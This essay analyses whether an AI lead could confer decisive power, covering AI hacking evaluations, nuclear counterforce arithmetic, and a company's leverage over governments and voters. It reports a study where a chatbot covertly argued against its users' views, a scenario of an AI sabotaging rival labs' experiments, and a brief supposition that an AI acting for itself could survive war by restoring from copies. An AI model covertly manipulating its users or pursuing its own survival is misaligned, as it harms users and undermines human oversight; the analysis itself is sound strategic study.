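A state that hacks much better than its rivals can read their secrets, disrupt their economies, and switch off systems that their armed forces need.

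Secret access can last for decades. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. They rigged the machines so they could read the customers' messages, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. But the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. AI might do better against such cautious rivals, because it could look for mistakes in equipment they build themselves.

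Disruption from cyberattacks has usually been brief. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

An attacker can also time a short outage to help its army. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. Ukrainian forces relied on some of them and switched to other links.

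### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and web browser.

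Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could then repair their systems before other developers built similar models. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in early June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

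Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it (for example, to take over the computer). On an index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure the second skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was two to three months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was probably four or five months.

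The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), denying that Mythos is any better than other models at finding flaws.

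### Breaking into whole networks

A real attack requires many steps in a row. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on the same simulated 32-step network attack that it later gave the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulation, focused on computers that run industrial machinery, in three of ten attempts.

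These networks were easy targets because the AI started inside them, nobody was defending them, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The British AI minister said nobody had expected an AI to solve the test until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

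AISI calls this result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models probably have abilities the test did not bring out. But the developers' safeguards were off, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and again no security team was watching. The result is strong evidence that AI can break into a fairly secure company network, but much weaker evidence that it can break into a military network whose operators expect an attack.

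Governments have said little about how they would use such models in a conflict. Anthropic says it has discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the US military's cyber force has its first dedicated AI budget this year and is working AI into attack and defence. The Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos in offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were helping the agency adapt the model. None of this is an official claim that AI could defeat a rival through hacking alone.

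### Why cyberattacks have seldom won anything

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that hacking cannot replace armies in disputes between states. Most of the damage is temporary. A victim with backups can restore its software, and the machines that run it usually survive. The victim can also disconnect the affected system and work by hand. Unless the attacker uses the outage to seize something, the victim recovers and is angrier than before. Gartzke therefore expected cyberattacks to help mainly states that already had strong armed forces.

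He also thought they were poor tools for making threats. A government can parade its tanks without making them less useful, but if it tells a rival which flaw it would use to black out the capital, the rival fixes the flaw. If it gives no details, the rival may think it is bluffing. If an attacker hides its identity, the victim does not know whose demands to meet.

Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known attempt to do lasting physical damage with a cyberattack. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds, and probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 there in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

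Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) used the case to dispute the idea that hacking lets weak actors hurt strong ones. The plant was not connected to the internet. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about its equipment and reportedly practised on copies of the centrifuges. Only rich states with large intelligence services could have done this. To stay hidden, the attackers also had to keep the damage small enough to look like ordinary breakdowns, which limited how much they could achieve.

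Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that neither attackers nor defenders have a general advantage, because costs depend on each side's skills and organisation and on the attacker's goal. Stealing files from a badly run company is cheap, but causing a precise physical effect can be very expensive. She estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran to defend against it, but that both sides thought the benefits were around a hundred times the costs, so the expense probably did not influence them much.

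### Cheaper and faster attacks

Gartzke, Lindsay and Slayton were writing about attacks that took skilled people months or years to prepare. Their claim that the effects are temporary depends partly on how often the attacker can strike again. If repairs take R hours and the next successful attack comes T hours after they finish, the system is down for this share of the time:

R / (R + T)

In Ukraine, restoring power took about six hours and the next blackout came a year later, so the attacks kept the power off for less than 0.1 per cent of the year. If AI found a new way into the grid one day after each repair, the power would be off for 20 per cent of the time. If it took only two hours, the power would be off for 75 per cent of the time. AI could also help the defender by speeding up repairs. Cutting them from six hours to 30 minutes would reduce that 75 per cent to 20 per cent.

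If the attacker stayed well ahead, a stream of short outages could therefore have much the same effect as a long one. The victim could still protect its most important systems from many attacks by disconnecting them, but a country that had to disconnect its banks, ports and power stations for months would suffer badly even if nobody attacked them again.

AI also weakens the argument that making a threat reveals the means of carrying it out. A state that knows of only two ways into a rival's networks loses half of them by demonstrating one, but a state that knows of thousands could use one to shut down a minor system as proof and keep the rest in reserve. The rival would then start looking for the others, perhaps with an AI of its own, and different searches often find the same flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review of Anthropic's public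 records, found that developers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. A secret stock of flaws would lose value in the same way, and faster as the rival's AI improved.

The high cost of Stuxnet is a weaker objection now that an AI can break into a company network for $50. But if Slayton's estimate of the benefits is right, states already thought the most valuable targets were worth attacking at the old prices, so cheaper attacks would mainly add thousands of less valuable targets. To attack a plant like Natanz, attackers would still need to know what equipment was inside and have a way to reach it. AI might help by sorting through stolen documents or simulating the machinery, but the attackers might still need a spy.

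Real attacks have changed less than the tests might suggest. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates in September 2026, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none used new kinds of weakness, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Many of the attackers were using cheap open models, so these attacks are a poor guide to what a major state could do with the best AI. They suggest that the first effect of AI is to let more people exploit weaknesses that organisations should have fixed long ago.

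### Repairing one's own systems first

A leader could use its AI to repair its own systems before rivals have similar AI, and then attack rivals that have not repaired theirs. Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally, the side that had it first would have an advantage in both attack and defense.

Project Glasswing was a peaceful trial of the first half of this plan. Anthropic reported in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

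Repairs were much slower when volunteers had to make them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to developers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Garrity found that almost five months after the project began, Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, although its dashboard showed 421. People had to check each finding, and Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of them to developers. Some of the rest may be minor or mistaken. Among flaws that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the developers 51.3 per cent.

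A determined government might be able to make these repairs faster. Companies that scanned their own code with a weaker Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. A government could order its ministries, power companies and arms makers to do the same. But every hospital, port and water company would need someone to install the fixes without breaking anything, so the leader would again depend on ordinary skills spread across its economy.

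Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an AI try thousands of attacks and needs only one to work, but a defender that lets an AI change a power station's software risks causing a blackout.

The leader also has little time. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Unless the leader's secret models are much further ahead than that, it would have about half a year to repair most of its important systems.

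The plan is harder still because rival states use many of the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment. If the leader publishes a fix, its rivals can install it too. If it keeps the fix secret, it can protect government computers but probably not millions of private ones, and someone may leak it. The US government already has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying. With AI, it might face that choice thousands of times a month. The leader would gain the most from flaws in software that only its rival uses, such as the control systems of the rival's weapons, but that software would be the hardest to obtain and study.

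### What lasting control would also need

Even if the leader repaired its own systems in time and could disable most of a rival's networks whenever it liked, it would still need soldiers to occupy and govern the rival. They would have to move in before the rival recovered. A nuclear-armed rival might also retaliate, unless the attack disabled its nuclear forces too.

The leader could instead demand obedience in return for leaving a government's networks alone, but this bargain would be hard to sustain. In the 1840s, the Chinese could see whether British soldiers had left a port that Britain had promised to return. A government that gave in to hackers could never be sure they had left its computers, so it would have a strong reason to replace those computers with systems the leader did not know. To stay in control, the leader would have to break into each replacement as well.

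It would also need people who could turn stolen information into decisions. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says in The Cipher Brief that most military AI projects stall between prototype and trusted use because they need clean data, clear legal authority and connections to old systems. Commanders would have to trust a hacking unit's access enough to plan a war around it.

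The most lasting use of a cyber lead might be to slow rival AI projects without trying to rule anyone. A leader with secret access to every major AI laboratory could watch their progress and introduce small errors that made their experiments fail. If the rivals blamed their own mistakes, the leader could stay ahead for longer with little effort. Stuxnet worked this way for a time, but it only slowed Iran's nuclear programme. AI developers check their results constantly and could repeat a suspicious experiment on separate computers. A rival that discovered the sabotage might respond as if the leader had attacked it openly.

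## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear power

An AI leader could break into a rival's networks and upgrade its own weapons, and still not dominate that rival if the rival could destroy the leader's cities. The United States, Russia and China each have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. To remove that threat, the leader would have to find the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and underground silos, destroy them before their crews could fire, and intercept any missiles that were launched.

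Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make it possible to disarm a nuclear power. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines sensors that locate even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, though only "if there is an industrial explosion". He does not estimate how often these methods would fail, which matters because a few surviving weapons could kill millions of people.

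### Finding submarines and launchers

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. One reason they gave in an interview with 80,000 Hours is that nuclear submarines are hard to detect. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. The submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

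AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that this could work. It proposes a large fleet of radar satellites to spot wakes, and satellites with lasers that can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. But wakes show up only in some conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and neither method could follow a submarine continuously, so the paper also proposes underwater drones.

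Winter-Levy expects the drones to struggle, because most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. A defender could jam them, or decoy them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay fairly close to home, where their navies can protect them.

Still, submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale believes it could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy thinks it never tracked enough for a disarming strike. In either case, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, so a force can stay vulnerable for years.

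Mobile launchers are probably an easier target for AI. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for Russian and Chinese launcher trucks. Whether a strike succeeds depends heavily on how old the last sighting is when the warhead arrives. A truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour for half an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen. If a warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, that circle has 100 times the area one warhead can cover. If the sighting is only five minutes old, the circle has about three times that area. Doubling the truck's speed makes either circle four times as large, which can offset part of the gain from better sensors.

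Edward Geist of the research institute RAND thinks AI could help the side that hides. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective and lets deterrence hold. Geist also co-wrote a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), which advises the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

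Geist's argument is weaker if only the attacker has good AI, because that AI might learn to recognise the defender's tricks. But even a very cheap trick, such as hanging a net over a road, can stop a camera from recording a launcher at all, which leaves the AI no image of the launcher to analyse.

### Destroying them before they fire

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that nuclear forces are easier to destroy than most people assume. That year they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it could plausibly destroy all of Russia's long-range weapons. In 2017 they calculated that an American land-based missile had a 74 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from 54 per cent in 1985. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance had risen from 9 to 80 per cent. They also thought better sensors were making mobile forces easier to find. Most of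 these improvements did not depend on advanced AI, so AI would add to an existing trend.

If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo and failures are independent, two warheads would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it, and five a 99.97 per cent chance. But using five per silo against a rival with 300 silos would take 1,500 warheads, about as many as the United States has deployed on its missiles.

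The attacker is also short of time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the target could detect it and launch its own missiles first. Pimpale points out that a submarine near the coast could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and he thinks a government would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a reply. But China has built two of its newest silo fields in its western deserts, around 2,000 kilometres from the nearest sea.

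In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. In a crisis, when the leader would have a more obvious reason to start a war, both countries would send out many more launchers and submarines, and an attack would be less likely to succeed.

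### The arithmetic of 200 weapons

Suppose a rival has 200 weapons, and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p to the power of 200:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 97 per cent | 6 | 0.2 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 2 | 13 per cent |
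| 99.9 per cent | 0.2 | 82 per cent |
| 99.95 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

An attacker with a 97 per cent chance of destroying each weapon will almost certainly face retaliation. It would need about a 99.95 per cent chance for each weapon to have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding retaliation.

Smaller arsenals are much easier to destroy. With a 97 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, an attacker would have a 54 per cent chance of destroying all 20 in an arsenal. A leader in AI might therefore be able to disarm North Korea long before it could disarm Russia. But to dominate the world it would have to disarm every major nuclear rival, probably at the same time. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each of two rivals, it would have an 81 per cent chance of disarming both.

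An attacker is more likely to destroy every weapon if the weapons survive or are destroyed in groups. Suppose the rival carries its 200 weapons on ten submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. Six weapons still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.2 to 74 per cent. Any submarine that does escape still has 20 weapons.

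All the weapons in an arsenal can depend on the same command system, so one cyberattack could disable them all. Suppose a cyberattack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping every launch order, and the attacker's strikes destroy 97 per cent of a 200-weapon arsenal, leaving six weapons. The chance of no retaliation is then about 80 per cent. Without the cyberattack, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon to achieve the same result. But if the rival detects the break-in and launches early, the attacker could face most of the arsenal instead of six weapons.

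### Cutting off the launch order

Lalwani says the American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to judge from outside. States probably guard them better than any other networks and run them on several kinds of software.

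Blocking the order might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which its commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may tell him to fire. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

A cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attack on the command system might gain a few minutes or hours. The delay would help only if the attacker could find and destroy the remaining weapons in that time.

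### Intercepting what remains

A missile defence system could make up for an imperfect strike. If the attacker destroys 97 per cent of the 200 weapons, six remain, and its defences need about a 98 per cent chance of stopping each one to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all.

Current defences are far too small to stop a nuclear power's missiles. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. An attacker could lower those odds with decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

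Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped about 99 per cent of 300 weapons. More than half of those were slow drones, and none travelled nearly as fast as an intercontinental missile. Stopping 99 per cent of 300 nuclear weapons would still let three through, which would be a catastrophe.

Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys. But the interceptors circle the Earth, so most of them are out of range at any moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more to stop a faster one. Pimpale thinks a superpower could afford about 100,000. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, that would stop around 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area, or about six missiles that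 each needed ten times as many interceptors. Such a system might stop the missiles that survived a very effective first strike, but it could not stop a whole arsenal.

Pimpale expects AI to make orbital missile defence affordable by automating engineering and paperwork. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, while an enemy missile still costs $1 million. Each interceptor then costs a tenth as much as a missile, but if each extra missile requires 1,600 more interceptors in orbit, the defender has to spend $160 million to stop it.

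Pimpale's evidence on costs also supports a smaller saving than the tenfold cut he needs. At two space companies he examined, research and administration made up between half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. To reach a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to make and launch their products for less than a third of what they now spend on those steps. Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper too, because some cost far more to design and test than to make. That is plausible, but someone would still have to manufacture and launch the interceptors. If each weighed 500 kilograms, 100,000 of them would weigh more than 100 times as much as the International Space Station.

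Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack coastal cities, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port before a war.

### Software or factories

A narrow lead would be most useful for the tasks that need only better analysis or software:

| Task | What software might do with existing equipment | What the leader would have to build |
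|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Get more from sonar and satellite data | Many satellites and underwater drones |
| Finding mobile launchers | Search images and intercepted signals faster | Radar satellites for constant coverage |
| Destroying silos | Choose targets and timing better | More warheads if the rival adds silos |
| Blocking launch orders | Break into command networks | Little, unless it also attacks bunkers and aircraft |
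| Intercepting missiles | Track warheads and recognise decoys | Tens of thousands of interceptors |

A leader could try to disarm a rival using only its existing satellites, sonar, missiles and hackers. This would hardly affect measured economic output, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not see that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence. But the strike would have to be almost perfect, because the leader would have only 44 interceptors to stop any missiles that survived.

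If the leader built a large missile defence first, it could tolerate a less effective strike, but rivals would see the construction. Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to build everything. A superpower might pay for it from its normal defence budget, so even this route doesn't require economy-wide growth, although it does require the factories, rockets and tax revenue of a very large economy.

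The rival could use those years to add weapons and decoys. China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 within a few years. Pimpale thinks the leader's AI would let it respond faster than the rival could, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees when the rival has no strong AI of its own. The paper concludes that the United States could probably not disarm China, which has a large AI industry, but that Russia and smaller nuclear powers would become vulnerable over time. The conclusion about China seems right, at least while its AI trails by months instead of years.

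### Trusting an untested plan

No government could rehearse a disarming strike against a rival's real submarines or command networks. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system's report of the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and be sure enough to attack. Suppose the president's advisers think the attack has a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, but also think there is a one in five chance that a mistake in the AI's methods makes the true figure 97 per cent. That possible mistake lowers the chance of destroying all 200 weapons, and so of facing no retaliation, from 90 to 72 per cent.

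American leaders did not launch a surprise attack on the Soviet Union even when it had no atomic weapons to retaliate with. A president facing a 28 per cent chance of losing at least one city would have much more reason to hold back.

The usual academic view is that a nuclear war is unwinnable if even a tenth of a large arsenal gets through. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, would accept some retaliation because they think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If they are right, AI could make a leading country's threats more credible well before that country could destroy all of its rival's weapons.

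An AI acting for itself might accept far greater losses. One commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests it could lose 99 per cent of its own side and then restore itself from surviving copies. But it would need chips, power stations and people or robots to maintain them, and a retaliating state would have good reason to target these.

### A rival's fear

A rival cannot measure the leader's chance of success, so it may react to a capability that does not exist. Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more weapons and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. They might also let lower-ranking officers fire if they lose contact with their leaders. Each of these steps makes a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav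 Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but a policy of launching within minutes might leave no time for that judgement.

Fear could also lead a government to attack deliberately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. A nuclear attack would still be nearly suicidal for the rival, because the leader has a second-strike force too. The rival would be more likely to sabotage AI projects or attack the satellites and underwater sensors that threatened its weapons. But the leader might mistake an attack on its satellites for the start of a nuclear war, since satellites also warn it of enemy missiles.

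Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win a race. A country that could survive being second for a while would have less reason to start a war over falling behind.

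## Turning a private AI lead into political power

A company that built the best AI would still have no army, no courts and no power to tax. It could not attempt a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed state, because it would have no missiles. It would have to work through a government to gain these capabilities. It could sell to the government, make the government dependent on it, or merge with it. It could also try to change what voters think, or help a faction seize the state.

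### Taking over an existing economy

Turning a private AI lead into political power does not require economic growth. Davidson estimates that a company would need almost nine years to outgrow the rest of the world. But a group that gained control of the US federal government, which already spends about $7 trillion a year, would immediately get its tax revenue and weapons, much as Cortés gave orders through a captive emperor. The change in control would not show up in GDP, which measures only what a country produces.

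Capturing a state could therefore give someone with a narrow lead a broad economic base, as long as taxpayers, soldiers and engineers kept working for the new rulers. But complete control of one state would not necessarily give them a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever took over the United States, for example, would still face Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons.

### Suppliers and their governments

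Governments buy AI from companies because companies now develop most of it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares the $3.3 billion the US government put into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. He thinks the leading laboratories are becoming powers in their own right and could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute over tax or regulation.

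A supplier's control over its product depends largely on who runs it. SpaceX runs the Starlink satellites itself, and in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. An AI company that answers a government's questions from its own data centres could refuse in the same way. If the company instead hands over a copy of the model to run on the government's computers, its influence comes mainly from the government wanting the next model.

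A government can also take over the company that supplies its AI. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, but Parliament began regulating it in 1773, gave ministers control of its political decisions in 1784, and ended its rule in 1858. An AI company has no army, so a government could move much faster. Segal says the Communist Party is already in command in China, even though companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's. After a takeover, the company's lead would belong to the state, and power would depend on which officials controlled the AI.

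### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how much leverage AI companies and governments have over each other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes it in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

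That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

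Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Officials' later actions suggest that they still wanted its AI. The military gave itself six months to stop using Claude, which Segal says was supporting American operations in Iran at the time. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his senior officials emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Several agencies later discussed using Claude Mythos Preview.

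The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national-security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

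The Pentagon could harm Anthropic far more than Anthropic could harm it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or switch off a copy it had delivered. Its restrictions were only contractual promises. Still, the government did not get the terms it wanted or carry out its threat to compel the company.

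Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A company whose model was a year ahead of every other would have much more leverage. The government's interest in Mythos and a split in the administration are both consistent with this. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had to restate its ban in September after remarks by the commerce secretary.

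Anthropic was not trying to rule anyone, and it offered to help the military switch to another supplier. But each side feared the other's control over AI. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of vital military AI should not keep control over its lawful uses. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

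### Changing voters' minds

A company might instead try to gain power through public opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes in the first two experiments. Participants who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards the proposal than those who chatted about something unrelated.

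| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

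In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

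Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a company could secretly do to its own users. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

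A one-point shift could still matter in a close election. Suppose half of all voters use a company's chatbot, half of those users oppose the company's favoured candidate, and 1 per cent of those who oppose the candidate switch sides. The candidate gains a quarter of a percentage point and the rival loses the same, so the margin changes by half a point. Joe Biden won Georgia and Arizona by less than that in 2020. But people probably change their vote less easily than their opinion of one economic policy, and the rival would be campaigning too.

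Neither experiment shows that AI can give anyone political control. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and small donations, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured views on a single policy. A company that wanted to rule would need officials to obey it after courts and rivals objected. Persuading one president or general might matter more than persuading a million voters, but neither study tested that.

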